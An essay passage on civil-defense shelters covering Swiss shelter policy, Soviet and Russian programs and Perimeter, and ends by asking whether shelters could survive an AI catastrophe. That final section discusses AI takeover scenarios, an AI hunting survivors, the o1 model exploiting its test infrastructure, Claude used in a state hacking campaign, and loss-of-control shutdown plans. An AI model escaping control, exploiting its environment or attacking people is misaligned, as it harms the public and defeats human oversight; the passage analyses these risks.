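The smallest shelters are the least economical to renew, and factories no longer make the hand-driven ventilators they use. The 2023 plan was to close these shelters wherever possible and replace them with public ones. Swissinfo reported about 100,000 of them in single homes. At seven places each, they would provide at most 700,000 places, so closing them all without replacement could have cut coverage in 2022 from 107 to about 99 percent of residents. BABS now says it has no plans to abolish small shelters altogether.

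### Twenty thousand people in a road tunnel

Switzerland's largest shelter was also a motorway tunnel, which opened in 1976 through the Sonnenberg hill in Lucerne. Planners designed it to hold 20,000 people, about a third of the city's inhabitants. Each of its two tubes would have held 10,000 people, in sections of 64. A seven-story cavern between the tubes contained a command post, a hospital with an operating theater, a radio studio and prison cells for 16 people.

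Tunnels and Tunnelling, a trade magazine, puts the cost at $32.5 million and says the motorway subsidized the shelter. A guide quoted in SwissCommunity's *Sonnenberg bunker is drawing attention due to the war in Ukraine* says instead that federal money for the shelter let Lucerne build its motorway cheaply. Sharing one excavation probably reduced the cost of both.

Traffic used the tunnel every day, so the beds and portable toilets were stored beside it. In an emergency, crews would have had to stop the traffic, set everything up on the road and close concrete doors that were five feet thick and weighed 350 tons each. Conradi reported that full preparation would take 50 hours, including 10 to 12 for the doors. To set up 20,000 beds in that time, crews would have had to average 400 an hour. Officials told him that people could move in almost immediately if necessary, but the tunnel would have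 given them little protection from blast until the doors closed.

In 1987 the authorities tested the conversion in an exercise called Ameise (German for "ant"). Swissinfo's *Surviving underground* says the exercise revealed serious flaws in the equipment and problems with transport and organization. Later accounts say that it lasted five days, that closing all four doors took 24 hours, about twice as long as Conradi had reported, and that the crews could not set up all the beds in a reasonable time. Officials then lowered the capacity to somewhere between 10,000 and 17,000 people. The Local's *Inside Switzerland's largest nuclear bunker* (2016) repeats a rumor that the doors never shut properly.

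Even if the crews had finished on time, the occupants would have been the first people to live in the tunnel. They would have given off about two megawatts of heat and all depended on the same ventilation plant, whereas a blower failure in an apartment block endangers perhaps 50 people. SwissCommunity describes residents entering through a service tunnel. At one person a second, 20,000 people would have needed five and a half hours to get in.

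The tunnel had food, water and power for two weeks. Zora Schelbert, who guides visitors through it, told WLRN that the social and psychological problems of such a large crowd were one reason for reducing the shelter's capacity. WLRN reports that it was cut to 2,000 places, all in the cavern, in 2002. Swissinfo says the site was mothballed in 2000, while Reuters' *Swiss close doors on giant nuclear shelter* (2006) says it was still being closed that October. The city has since used the space to house refugees and homeless people, and some asylum seekers have protested against being put there.

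### Why the policy lasted

Swiss builders had to pay for a shelter as part of the cost of a new building, whether or not voters were worried about war that year. American presidents, by contrast, needed Congress to approve shelter money every year, and it usually refused most of what they asked for. The Swiss federal government subsidized shelters for years, but the duty on builders remained after the subsidies ended. Owners also got a usable cellar, which made the expense easier to accept.

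The Swiss program was also public, and it worked better the more people knew about it, whereas Congress's bunker at the Greenbrier lost its purpose when a newspaper described it. Swiss phone books carried emergency instructions. The authorities do not publicize shelter assignments, but only because the assignments change constantly and old lists would cause confusion.

Swiss neutrality also gave the program a political meaning. Silvia Berger Ziauddin, a historian at the University of Bern, told WLRN that the Swiss had pictured their country as an island of calm since the First World War, and that in the Cold War they applied this image to the shelter. Schools also taught this image. She described a week of lessons in which children watched civil defense films, drew shelters and sometimes spent a night in one. Their drawings showed death and chaos above ground and, below it, the family sitting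 with their pet while the father read.

Opponents, particularly in the peace movement of the 1980s, objected that the shelters made nuclear war look survivable and therefore more acceptable. The children's drawings suggest they had a point, because they don't show what happens after the family leaves the shelter. Switzerland imports much of its food, and its suppliers would not have recovered in the two weeks people spent underground. But the shelters could hardly have tempted Switzerland to start a nuclear war, since it had no nuclear weapons. The danger was complacency, and it is difficult to show how much the shelters contributed to it. Berger Ziauddin herself says that life in a bunker would have been nothing like what the children imagined.

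A red civil defense book that the government sent to every household in 1969 also caused a long controversy. The Swiss National Museum's *The civil defence of 1969* (2022) says the book remained an embarrassment for years. Much of the anger was about the book's warnings of subversion at home, so the controversy is weaker evidence of what people thought about shelters.

The Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986 prompted a more practical complaint. Heinz Mueller of the Civil Defence Union, a private group, told Conradi that the policy assumed two or three weeks of rising tension in which to prepare. He said a reactor accident would give no such warning, and that without toilets and beds people would have to leave their shelters after a few days, "radio-activity or not". The head of the federal civil defense office replied, correctly, that an ordinary cellar would give substantial protection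 at first, though this was also an argument against paying for blast doors.

### Retreat and return

Parliament debated ending the system in 2010 and 2011. After the meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, according to Jordi, parliament decided that the shelters were a useful national reserve. It kept the principle of a place for everyone but cut back on construction. From 2012, builders generally had to provide shelters only in larger developments, and only where places were short.

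Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the assumption of several years' warning. So many people contacted the authorities about shelters that BABS issued a fact sheet saying no special measures were needed for the time being. Officials then revised the plan they had drafted before the war. The government approved new rules on October 22, 2025, which took effect with the higher fee on January 1, 2026. Municipalities must now equip all public shelters with bunks and dry toilets. Extensions and conversions that add living space count as new buildings, and cantons can require shelters in buildings with fewer than 38 rooms where shelter places are short.

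Swiss civil defense had about 57,000 members in January 2025, short of its target of 72,000, and BABS's *BZG-Revision (Alimentierung Teil 1)* (2025) projected a fall to about 50,000 by 2030 if recruitment did not improve. The government responded by raising the maximum age of service to 40, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to raise maximum civil defence age to 40*. In July 2026, Swissinfo's *Army considers bringing Switzerland's disused bunkers back into service* reported that the defense ministry was also considering reusing old military bunkers.

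Jordi says the shelters can still protect against the physical effects of modern weapons, though not against a direct strike meant to kill the people inside. He sees a more immediate problem in cities like Kyiv, where daily life continues between air raids and people may be far from home when the sirens sound. About 29 percent of Swiss workers commute. Switzerland stopped requiring shelters in workplaces in 2004, and BABS has now commissioned a study of how to protect commuters. Dahm (2025) reported in *Bunkers for commuters* that BABS was considering train stations, garages and tunnels, but only as cover against conventional attacks.

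## Soviet civil defense and leadership shelters

The Soviet Union had blast shelters for about one city dweller in nine, whereas Switzerland set out to build a shelter place for every resident. The Soviet plan was to move most of the other city dwellers to the countryside before a war began. In the 1970s some American strategists feared that this plan would let the Soviet Union fight a nuclear war and recover from it, while others doubted that it would work at all.

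### Training, shelters and evacuation

By the 1950s civil defense training was probably compulsory for most able-bodied adults. A Soviet deputy minister claimed that 85.5 percent of the population had taken a basic course on atomic attack, a figure the CIA thought might be somewhat inflated. The CIA's public study *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) counted more than 100,000 full-time staff and more than 16 million people in civil defense units, many of whom did little. The CIA's secret update, *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986), reported that citizens ignored the lectures and treated exercises as social occasions.

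The Soviet program protected leaders first, then essential workers, then everyone else. Most of the shelters that American analysts identified were at workplaces. In a crisis, important factories would have kept running with two shifts, one working near a shelter and the other staying outside the city. Some shelters were under housing, and an informant quoted in the CIA's *Civil Defense Shelters in Moscow and Tbilisi* (1960) described a decree requiring them beneath Moscow buildings of more than six stories.

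The CIA estimated in 1978 that Moscow's subway stations could hold 240,000 to 480,000 people and its tunnels four times as many. But it left subways out of its national total for shelter capacity, because the Soviet authorities might need them for evacuation and analysts did not know whether the tunnels had life-support equipment. The 1960 informant had said the subway lacked airtight doors.

Most other city residents would have had to leave. Each had an assigned area on collective farms, where farmers held lists of the people they were to take in, according to a congressional study reproduced by Atomic Archive. Once ordered to evacuate, people would have had a few hours to prepare before gathering at factories, schools and stations to leave by bus, train or car, or on foot. The CIA thought that evacuation would take two or three days for most of the urban population and up to a week for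 the largest cities. In 1986 it estimated that the authorities might have to move 92 million people out of 331 cities. The 1978 study found no evidence that any large city had rehearsed an evacuation by actually moving people.

The Soviet plan to evacuate cities depended on several days' warning. Evacuating was dangerous because American satellites would have seen the cities emptying, and the United States might have struck first. The same problem made it hard to send Congress to the Greenbrier. The CIA suggested that Soviet officials might begin in secret, for example by sending children away as if to summer camp.

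Evacuees also needed protection from fallout. Sovietologist's *How Many Bomb Shelters Were There in the USSR?* (2010), a post on the historian Edward Geist's blog, mentions a Soviet article's claim that workers in the 1970s were building places in fallout shelters for four to five million people a year in the countryside. At that pace, building places for 92 million people would have taken about 20 years. The CIA expected most evacuees to shelter at first in the basements and inner rooms of ordinary village buildings.

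### What the Soviet Union built

Early American estimates of Soviet civil defense were far too high. Time's *Russia Shelters on the Other Side*, written as the United States was starting its own public shelters, put Soviet spending at $500 million a year and said that more than 30 percent of the population had shelters. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had closed the whole civil defense program at the end of 1959, and his government revived it only in 1961.

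*Armageddon Insurance* (Geist 2019) compares the American and Soviet civil defense programs using American, Russian and Ukrainian archives. Geist's earlier article on Soviet shelters, summarized in Sovietologist's *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense* (2012), covers the years from 1953 to the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union spent most of its civil defense money on shelters in that period and built a significant number, but they were too few and technically too weak to save the population from an all-out thermonuclear attack.

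Geist also collected counts for individual cities, including more than 7,000 shelters in Moscow, 4,003 in St. Petersburg and about 300 in Tula. Tula's shelters had places for about 100,000 of its roughly 500,000 residents, about twice the share the CIA estimated for cities of that size, perhaps because Tula makes weapons. From these counts and the archives, Geist judged that the CIA was about right in estimating that the country had shelter places for 11.2 percent of city residents in 1984.

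### The American estimates and their assumptions

| | 1978 study | 1986 study | What the 1978 figure depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Shelter space for about 110,000 | About 179,000 to protect | Who counts as a leader |
| City residents with a blast-shelter place | 10 to 20 percent | 11.2 percent | Floor space per person |
| Annual cost | 400 million rubles, or $2 billion | 470 million rubles, or $4.5 billion | Which parts of the program to include |
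| Casualties with a few hours' preparation or less | Well over 100 million | At least 162 million | A single American strike, not aimed at civilians |
| Casualties after full evacuation | Low tens of millions | At least 30 million | The same strike, after a week or more of preparation |

The CIA defined leaders broadly. Only about 5,000 of the 110,000 people it counted were national or republic officials. Another 63,000 ran regions, cities and urban districts, 2,000 managed key installations, and about 40,000 belonged to civil defense staffs.

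Analysts estimated in 1978 that more than 15,000 shelters could hold 10 million city residents at one square meter each, or 20 million at half a square meter. At half a square meter, people would have been packed about as tightly as in the last 20 hours of the Pittsburgh shelter trial. Halving the space would also have doubled the heat that the ventilation had to remove. *Shelters in Soviet war survival strategy*, an American technical report, describes equipment for long stays but limited food in apartment-house shelters. According to the study reproduced by Atomic Archive, some blast shelters might not stay habitable until the fallout had decayed.

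A CIA memo records that reviewers of a draft wanted to cut the extrapolated shelter statistics because people could misuse them. The CIA was confident in 1978 that further work would raise its estimate, but the 1986 figure was near the bottom of the range, partly because it included towns as small as 25,000 people, which had fewer places per resident.

The cost estimate for 1976 covered only full-time staff, military civil defense units and blast shelters. It came to about 400 million rubles, or $2 billion. The dollar figure is what the same things would have cost in the United States, so it is a misleading measure of Soviet effort. Manpower cost 160 million rubles, about 40 percent of the ruble total, but $1.4 billion, or 70 percent of the dollar total. That works out to $8.75 per ruble for manpower, compared with $2.50 for everything else. The program looked so large in dollars mainly because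 American wages were high. In rubles, it came to less than 1 percent of estimated Soviet defense spending.

The casualty figures include the injured. In 1978 the CIA expected more than half of the casualties to die in the worst case, and about half to die after a full evacuation. That implies well over 50 million deaths without evacuation and perhaps 10 to 15 million with it. The analysts assumed that the Soviet Union struck first and the United States retaliated once, immediately. They also assumed, implausibly, that American forces stayed on ordinary peacetime alert while the Soviet Union spent a week emptying its cities. The 1978 study covered only the first month of casualties. The 1986 study covered about six weeks and left out hunger and disease.

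### The dispute over Soviet advantage

Paul Nitze, a former arms control negotiator, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1976 that Soviet civil defense was helping to upset the nuclear balance. In his scenario, the Soviet Union could evacuate its cities in a crisis and then destroy much of the American missile and bomber force. The surviving American weapons could kill only a small share of the dispersed population, while the Soviet Union would still have enough missiles to destroy American cities. An American president who foresaw this might back down.

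T. K. Jones, who had advised the American negotiators, made the detailed case in a 1977 study for Boeing. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency answered with its own study in December 1978. Atomic Archive gives the results of both. The table converts Jones's percentages into numbers of people, using a Soviet population of 262 million.

| Case | Study | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|
| City residents walk for a day and don't dig shelters | Jones | 27 percent, about 71 million |
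| City residents walk for a day and dig shelters | Jones | 4 percent, about 10 million |
| Full evacuation, no fallout protection | Jones | 8 percent, about 21 million |
| Full evacuation, hasty shelters | Jones | 2 percent, about 5 million |
| Evacuation | Arms control agency | 25 to 35 million |
| Evacuation, and the United States aims at evacuees | Arms control agency | About 50 million |
| The same, with reserve weapons exploded on the ground | Arms control agency | 70 to 85 million |

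A rough calculation shows why digging made so much difference. Jones assumed that a day's walk would spread a city's residents over a circle 30 miles in radius, or about 2,800 square miles. A one-megaton explosion on the ground wrecks houses out to about 2.6 miles, so covering the circle with blast that strong would take more than 130 such explosions.

Fallout reaches much farther. Suppose half the explosion's energy comes from fission, and 60 percent of the fission products land evenly over 1,000 square miles. By the fallout rules used earlier, someone in the open from the sixth hour to the end of the second week would receive almost 1,700 rads, several times a lethal dose. About three warheads could therefore threaten everyone in the circle who had no cover. A shelter with a protection factor of 40 would reduce the dose to 42 rads.

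Jones had some evidence that people could dig their own shelters. In American tests, families with tools and instructions built adequate fallout shelters in 24 to 36 hours. In 1981, when he was a Pentagon official, he told a reporter that Americans could protect themselves the same way: "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it." But the families in the tests were not exhausted refugees, and Russian soil is frozen or muddy for much of the year. The arms control agency assumed that between one-third and two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection from fallout.

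Its most pessimistic cases were also weak because they required a president to order the deliberate killing of refugees, and American officials said that attacking civilians for its own sake was not their policy. The threat to Soviet leaders was more credible. The CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* includes a comment that all Soviet leadership shelters were hardened to at least 50 psi, compared with about 30 psi for some American regional shelters. By the formula used for Cheyenne Mountain, a 170-kiloton Minuteman warhead with a CEP of 0.2 nautical miles would have had about a 93 percent chance of destroying a 50-psi shelter and about a 39 percent chance of destroying one built to 600 psi.

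The United States still had to find the shelters. The 1986 study estimated that there were more than 1,000 relocation sites outside the cities and considered about 275 of them vital to running a war. Two warheads for each would have used a small part of the American arsenal. The 1978 study judged that every fixed leadership shelter analysts had identified was vulnerable to direct attack, but assumed that the top leaders had other arrangements.

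Evacuation could not protect factories, either. Soviet plans called for spreading industry out, but new plants were often built beside old ones. Boeing's tests suggested that burying or padding machinery might let workers restart it sooner. The arms control agency, however, called hardening above-ground plants futile. Whether or not such measures worked, millions of evacuees would have needed food and fuel from a damaged economy.

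American intelligence agencies did not fully adopt Nitze's view. In 1978 the CIA doubted that civil defense would embolden Soviet leaders to risk a nuclear attack, since they could not be confident it would work. The 1986 study said Soviet leaders believed the program gave them an advantage over the United States, but the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, seeing no sign that they thought it made more than a marginal difference.

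### What the archives support

The archives partly support Nitze's side on the program's scale, since the shelters existed and the Soviet government spent scarce resources on them. But there is little support for the claim that Soviet leaders saw civil defense as an advantage they could use. They grew more skeptical of it from the mid-1970s, and after the Chernobyl reactor accident in 1986 the civil defense organization turned increasingly to peacetime disasters. According to the conclusion of Geist's book, neither Soviet nor American officials regarded their own program as a success.

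Geist (2014), in a talk also called *Armageddon Insurance*, argued that domestic politics shaped civil defense in both countries, sometimes against their governments' declared strategy. American analysts who treated every Soviet shelter as part of a plan to win a war therefore probably overestimated how strategic Soviet planning was. Some Soviet records remain classified, though, and no archive can show whether 92 million people would have reached their assigned farms.

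### Moscow's deep bunkers, Yamantau and Kosvinsky

The evidence for the deepest leadership sites is much less complete. Overhead photographs can show digging, entrances and roads, but they seldom show what a site is for. In the 1960s the CIA still called some reported shelters around Moscow "alleged", as in its *Identification of Certain Alleged Civil Defense Shelters Moscow Area, USSR* (1966).

By 1986 the CIA was confident that Moscow had an enormous system of deep underground complexes connected by public and special subway lines, so the special subway, popularly called Metro-2, is more than a rumor. Lewis, in *The Mineshaft Gap*, describes a bunker beneath the Kremlin and another at Ramenki, near Moscow State University, which together could reportedly hold 10,000 people and might operate independently for months. He attributes these claims to a leaked intelligence report, but his notes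 cite a 1991 Pentagon publication. Metro-2's reported extension to bunkers outside the city near Voronovo and Sharapovo is less certain, although in 1971 American photo analysts wrote about hardened command facilities near Moscow.

Yamantau and Kosvinsky are mountains in the Urals. Work at Yamantau began in 1978 and drew attention in the 1990s because it seemed to resume after the Cold War. General Eugene Habiger, head of US Strategic Command, said in 1998 that the site had millions of square feet of underground space, but "We don't have a clue as to what they're doing there." Claims that it is a bunker for Russia's leaders go beyond that evidence, and Lewis says the site now appears to be abandoned. He describes Kosvinsky as a command post roughly comparable to Raven Rock, but his source is a 1999 book by Bill Gertz, a journalist known for publishing leaked American intelligence. There are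 no public pictures of the inside of either site.

### Perimeter

Because leaders might die before reaching a bunker, the Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had killed them or cut them off. It entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about how it worked comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, and from David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009).

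In a crisis, Soviet leaders would have switched on Perimeter, giving advance permission to retaliate. A small crew in a deep bunker would then have monitored instruments that detected light, radiation and ground shocks from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the instruments showed evidence of explosions and the crew had lost contact with the leadership, it could have launched command rockets, which would have flown over the country broadcasting launch orders to the nuclear missiles below.

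Soviet designers considered making Perimeter, popularly known as "Dead Hand", fully automatic, but by Hoffman's account they kept people in the final step. *Planning for Nuclear Armageddon*, a 2021 Crisis Group podcast with Geist as a guest, still described automatic launch systems as "rumoured". Perimeter's existence is better established, since the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was on duty. Former American missile officer Bruce Blair wrote that Kosvinsky was a critical link in the system, but Russia has not confirmed Kosvinsky's role.

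Perimeter's best justification was that a leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was false, because retaliation would follow even if he died. The system could also have discouraged an attack on the leadership, but only if the United States knew about it, and the Soviet Union kept it secret. The crew's judgment was the last protection against faulty sensors and broken communication lines.

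### Russia repairs its shelters

After 1991 the Russian government lost control of many civilian shelters through privatization. Geist reported that some had become parking garages, dance clubs or marijuana plantations. A 2016 audit described by Meduza's *The West could lift Ukraine’s long-range missile restrictions any day now* (2024) counted 16,448 protective structures. For 20 years the state had not paid to maintain 16,271 of them. The federal duty to provide shelters covered mainly defense workers, hospital staff and patients who could not be moved, and left everyone else to local authorities.

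Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 eventually exposed Russian border regions to missiles and drones. By September 2024, local authorities had installed several hundred small above-ground shelters in the Belgorod region and dozens in Kursk. Officials also promoted a stronger modular shelter for 54 to 150 people, but Meduza found that most of the shelters installed could protect only against drones.

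Russia began a national program to repair its bomb shelters in May 2025. Charter97's *Россия решила восстановить более 20 000 бомбоубежищ* (2026), from a Belarusian opposition news site, cites emergencies ministry data for 2022 showing that almost 67 percent of shelters were unfit for use and only 16 percent were fully usable. Inspectors had found flooding, rot and missing doors. The emergencies minister said in February 2026 that repairs were under way on more than 20,000 shelters in 82 regions. The ministry estimated the cost at 155 billion rubles (about $1.9 billion), or at most $94,000 per shelter.

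The Moscow Times' *Russian Regions Turn to Residents and Businesses to Fund Bomb Shelters* (2026) reported that some regions were passing the cost of shelters on to residents and businesses. *Rușii ajung să plătească pentru adăposturile anti-bombardament*, a Romanian summary of that report, says that a management company in Yekaterinburg planned to charge residents 841 rubles each, about $10, to convert underground parking. In Omsk, parents were asked to help buy supplies for a kindergarten's basement shelter.

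On November 30, 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed a law that put shelter upkeep under permanent state control, according to RIA Novosti's *Путин подписал закон о госконтроле за сооружениями гражданской обороны* (2026). Its stated purpose includes protection from missiles and drones, as Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Системы оповещения и бомбоубежища возьмут на постоянный госконтроль* (2026) explains. A repaired basement can help against those threats even when people don't have days to evacuate. Alexey Arbatov, a Russian security analyst quoted by Russian Life (2024), was much less hopeful about the new shelters in a nuclear war. He recalled a 1980s saying that the survivors would envy the dead, and said the shelters would ensure that there was "someone to envy".

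## Whether shelters could outlast an AI catastrophe

Most Cold War shelters could protect people only from an enemy that attacked once and then stopped. An AI system that had escaped human control might stay active after its first attack and go on searching for survivors. Writers on the subject disagree about whether a shelter would help, partly because they have different catastrophes in mind.

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, described building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilization recover when people outside could not. He thought the bet would fail in the case of runaway AI because the people inside would die. He classed runaway AI with alien invasion as an "overkill" disaster, in which powerful hostile forces "would probably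 have little trouble destroying any survivors". He gave no further argument for this and didn't discuss how an AI would find people or how long that would take.

Some advocates of refuges accept the point and recommend them mainly against "non-agentic" risks, meaning dangers that do not plan or pursue anyone.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates Beckstead's claim with a story. In the worse of its two endings, an AI that replaced the leading American and Chinese systems has an enormous robot economy by 2030. The AI infects almost everyone with slow-acting biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. The story adds no evidence for Beckstead's claim, because it is a best guess at one possible future and covers the bunkers in half a sentence.

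Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the story gives the leading AI enormous powers while everyone else's defenses hardly improve. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate detection and quarantine by three, and stronger immune defenses by 1.5. The combined factor of 18 would stop even measles from spreading, since a measles patient infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

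Buterin's defenses depend on three conditions. Local authorities independent of the AI must run physical security, including defense against drones. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody tries to resist. He thinks an AI already in a powerful position might not attack if the attack had a good chance of partly failing, though he doesn't promise a clean human victory.

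This argument supports well-defended cities more than bunkers. A few hundred people underground would have no comparable AI to help them, and an attacker that had destroyed every city would lose little if they survived.

### Danger that fades and danger that doesn't

Fallout becomes less dangerous while people wait. By the decay rule behind the two-week shelter stay, all the radiation after the first hour adds up to

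$$\int_1^\infty R_1\,t^{-1.2}\,dt = 5R_1$$

where $R_1$ is the dose rate one hour after the explosion. However long people wait, the total is no more than five hours' worth at that first rate. If the rate outside starts at 1,000 roentgens an hour, the total is 5,000, and a shelter with a protection factor of 40 reduces it to 125. Most people would survive that even if they never left.

The danger from a search might not fade at all. Suppose that an AI has the same chance $p$ of finding a particular shelter every month, and that discovery means death. The chance of surviving for $n$ months is then

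$$S = (1-p)^n$$

With a 5 percent chance each month, the occupants have a 54 percent chance of surviving one year and a 0.2 percent chance of surviving ten. The 5 percent is only illustrative, since nobody has any data from which to estimate it. Smaller values make a large difference:

| Chance of discovery each month | Survival after 1 year | After 10 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 54% | 0.2% | Practically zero |
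| 1% | 89% | 30% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 89% | 55% |

Waiting does not help against a constant danger. A group that has hidden for nine years is as likely to die in the next month as it was in its first. Extra food lets the group stay hidden longer but doesn't bring it closer to a safe time to leave.

Building many shelters would delay the loss of the last one. If each of 1,000 shelters had a 5 percent risk of being destroyed each month, the chance that at least one survived would be 88 percent after ten years but less than half a percent after twenty. These figures assume that finding one shelter doesn't help the AI find others. In practice, one construction company's records could reveal dozens.

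A real search could become less dangerous over time if the AI found the shelters that were easiest to find and then stopped looking, or more dangerous as the AI built better sensors. A shelter has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the monthly risk falls fast enough that its sum over all future months is finite, as it is for fallout.

### Four catastrophes

Whether the Cold War assumptions hold depends on what the AI does after the initial disaster, if it is still running. The table compares four possibilities. In the last, people try to contain an AI by shutting down networks or electrical power.

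| Cold War assumption | AI searches for survivors | AI takes land and resources | AI causes a war or pandemic, then is no longer active | People order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The danger fades within weeks | No | No, it grows | For fallout, but perhaps not for disease | Only if people remove the AI quickly |
| Secrecy protects the site | Only if it lasts for years | Hardly, and it may do harm | Mainly against other survivors | Hardly |
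| There is time to get inside | Perhaps none | Perhaps months or years | Minutes for missiles, perhaps none for a silent infection | Yes, if officials give notice |
| The site can communicate | Transmitting may reveal it | Perhaps, over networks the AI controls | Yes, over damaged links | Only over links left running |
| Stored supplies are enough | No | No | At first | If the shutdown is short |
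| There is a world to return to | Only if someone stops the AI | Less every year | Yes, though damaged | Yes |

### An AI that searches for survivors

The Greenbrier bunker stayed secret for thirty years, but its caretakers were hiding it from reporters and foreign spies, who could each follow only a few leads. An AI with access to bank payments, building permits, satellite images and phone locations could check far more leads, and might identify most shelters before the catastrophe began. Switzerland's 370,000 shelters would be easy to find because inspectors keep records of them.

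A shelter that appeared in no record would still give off heat, since most of its occupants' body heat would eventually leave with the stale air. It is unknown whether an AI's sensors could pick out that warm air across a whole continent. Submarines release their heat into the sea and can move. Beckstead notes that American nuclear submarines can stay underwater for more than 90 days, though their crews would eventually run out of food.

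Supplies would be a problem even for a shelter that stayed hidden. Beckstead found that government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food, although one private builder advertised stays of up to five years. A group hiding for decades would have to grow its food underground and repair everything itself.

Radio contact would also be risky. A receiver is much harder to detect than a transmitter, so a group could listen safely for news if anyone was left to broadcast it. However, the group could not easily tell a real all-clear from one the AI had faked.

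AI agents have already broken into networked systems without permission. In 2024, OpenAI described a cybersecurity test in which the program its o1 model was supposed to attack failed to start. The model found a badly configured part of the test's own infrastructure and used it to get the answer. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations and had got into a few. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in only at a few decision points.

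A shelter with online ventilation controls, door locks or supplier accounts could be open to the same kind of intrusion. But these incidents are not evidence about whether an AI could physically search for shelters, because both models worked entirely through computers. Neither had to find a hidden building, get through a blast door or operate a fleet of drones.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Because people live in widely scattered places, showing that an AI could cause a global disaster does not show that it could reach everyone. Beckstead similarly argued that more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples would be hard to kill in most disasters, though he did not apply this point to a hostile AI.

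An AI would keep searching for survivors only if it had the machines, energy and reason to do so. *AI 2027* assumes a worldwide robot economy, which would provide the machines and energy. In its scenario, the AI initially kills people because they have become an obstacle to expansion, which is a weaker reason to pursue a few families in a remote cave. An AI might still pursue them to remove any future threat. This evidence doesn't rule out shelters, but it doesn't justify relying on them either.

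### An AI that takes land and resources

An AI could also destroy a shelter by building over it, without looking for anyone. In *AI 2027*, the AI spends about three months building around people before it attacks, covering prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels. The story suggests that a fully robotic economy might double in about a year. If the AI kept building instead of attacking, and the land it used doubled at the same rate, it would go from covering 1 percent of the world's land to covering all of it in less than seven years.

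People in a shelter would then be in growing danger from construction, pollution and the loss of farmland, and thick walls would protect them only briefly. Beckstead puts disasters that permanently ruin the environment, such as extreme climate change, in a separate category and says refuges do not solve the problem these disasters cause. This kind of AI catastrophe fits that category better than overkill, since the people inside might survive for years but would have nowhere to go afterwards.

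Hiding could even be harmful. If the AI avoided inhabited places whenever that took little effort, it would need to have information about where people lived. It might leave a visible village alone but dig up a secret shelter to lay a foundation.

The slow pace would at least give people time to move or to resist while they still controlled some territory and industry, and either would probably do more good than going underground. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live on, even comfortably, but without any real influence over the future. A shelter can sometimes prevent deaths, but it can't restore that influence.

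### A war or pandemic with no AI left active

Cold War shelters would be most useful if an AI caused a nuclear war and then stopped working or lost the means to do further harm. The blast and fallout would be the same as in a war started by people. Beckstead cites a 1979 congressional study which estimated that an all-out nuclear war would kill 35 to 77 percent of Americans within 30 days. Even at the upper end, nearly a quarter of the population would survive the first 30 days, and fallout shelters could raise that share.

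Cold War plans are less suited to a pandemic. Swiss shelters have filters against biological agents, but these don't help if someone carries the infection inside. To avoid a silent infection like the one described in *AI 2027*, people would need to be in the shelter before anyone knew about it. The shelter would have to be permanently occupied, with a long quarantine for newcomers. Without quarantine, staff who rotated every 90 days, as many officials did after September 11, could bring the disease in.

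The stay could also be much longer than two weeks. Fallout decays at a known rate, but an outbreak continues for as long as the disease can spread to new hosts. An engineered germ might survive in animals or soil. Occupants would need laboratory tests to know when it was safe to leave, and Cold War shelters had only radiation meters.

Beckstead doubts that people in a refuge would be the only survivors of a pandemic, because someone would have to infect remote communities deliberately, perhaps by spraying them from the air. But he allows that a refuge might hold the only survivors able to rebuild an advanced society.

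Some earlier writers wanted refuges built for that purpose. The economist Robin Hanson thought a refuge permanently housing 100 people could significantly improve humanity's chances of survival. He suggested filling it with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, since 100 people could not run modern industry. Beckstead answered that many farmers and hunters would probably survive elsewhere, so a refuge would add little to the total. In 2001 the United States sent career managers underground, whose skills would be valuable if tens of millions of people survived but almost useless if only a hundred did.

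A refuge would also hold only a tiny part of the world's remaining food in grain stores, warehouses and herds. Beckstead thinks its advantage in a famine would be isolation, because a hidden group could keep its supplies while people outside fought over theirs or shared them too thinly for anyone to survive. After a wider social collapse, a refuge might be the only place with skilled people, food and tools together and organized. He considers these the most promising uses of refuges but thinks other measures, such as better biosecurity and ways to increase food production quickly, would probably do more good.

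All of this assumes that the AI is inactive. Survivors of a nuclear war can measure the radiation outside their shelter, but survivors of an AI catastrophe would have no instrument for checking that every copy of the AI was gone. If they reconnected surviving data centers too soon, they might restart it.

### A shutdown that people order

Governments might create the emergency themselves by turning off the infrastructure that a dangerous AI runs on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a plan for loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. No response plan will work if regaining control is impossible, so Gruetzemacher wants safeguards that keep it possible, such as robots that stop unless people regularly renew their authorization, and power plants with physical shutoffs that no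 hacker can bypass.

Where control is still recoverable, he would cut off what the AI needs to operate. He sorts the measures into three classes:

| Class | What people shut down | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data center | Limited |
| 1 | Groups of data centers, networks or robots | Severe damage to the economy and supply chains |
| 2 | Power and other critical infrastructure over a wide area | Loss of medical care, food and water, perhaps for billions of people |

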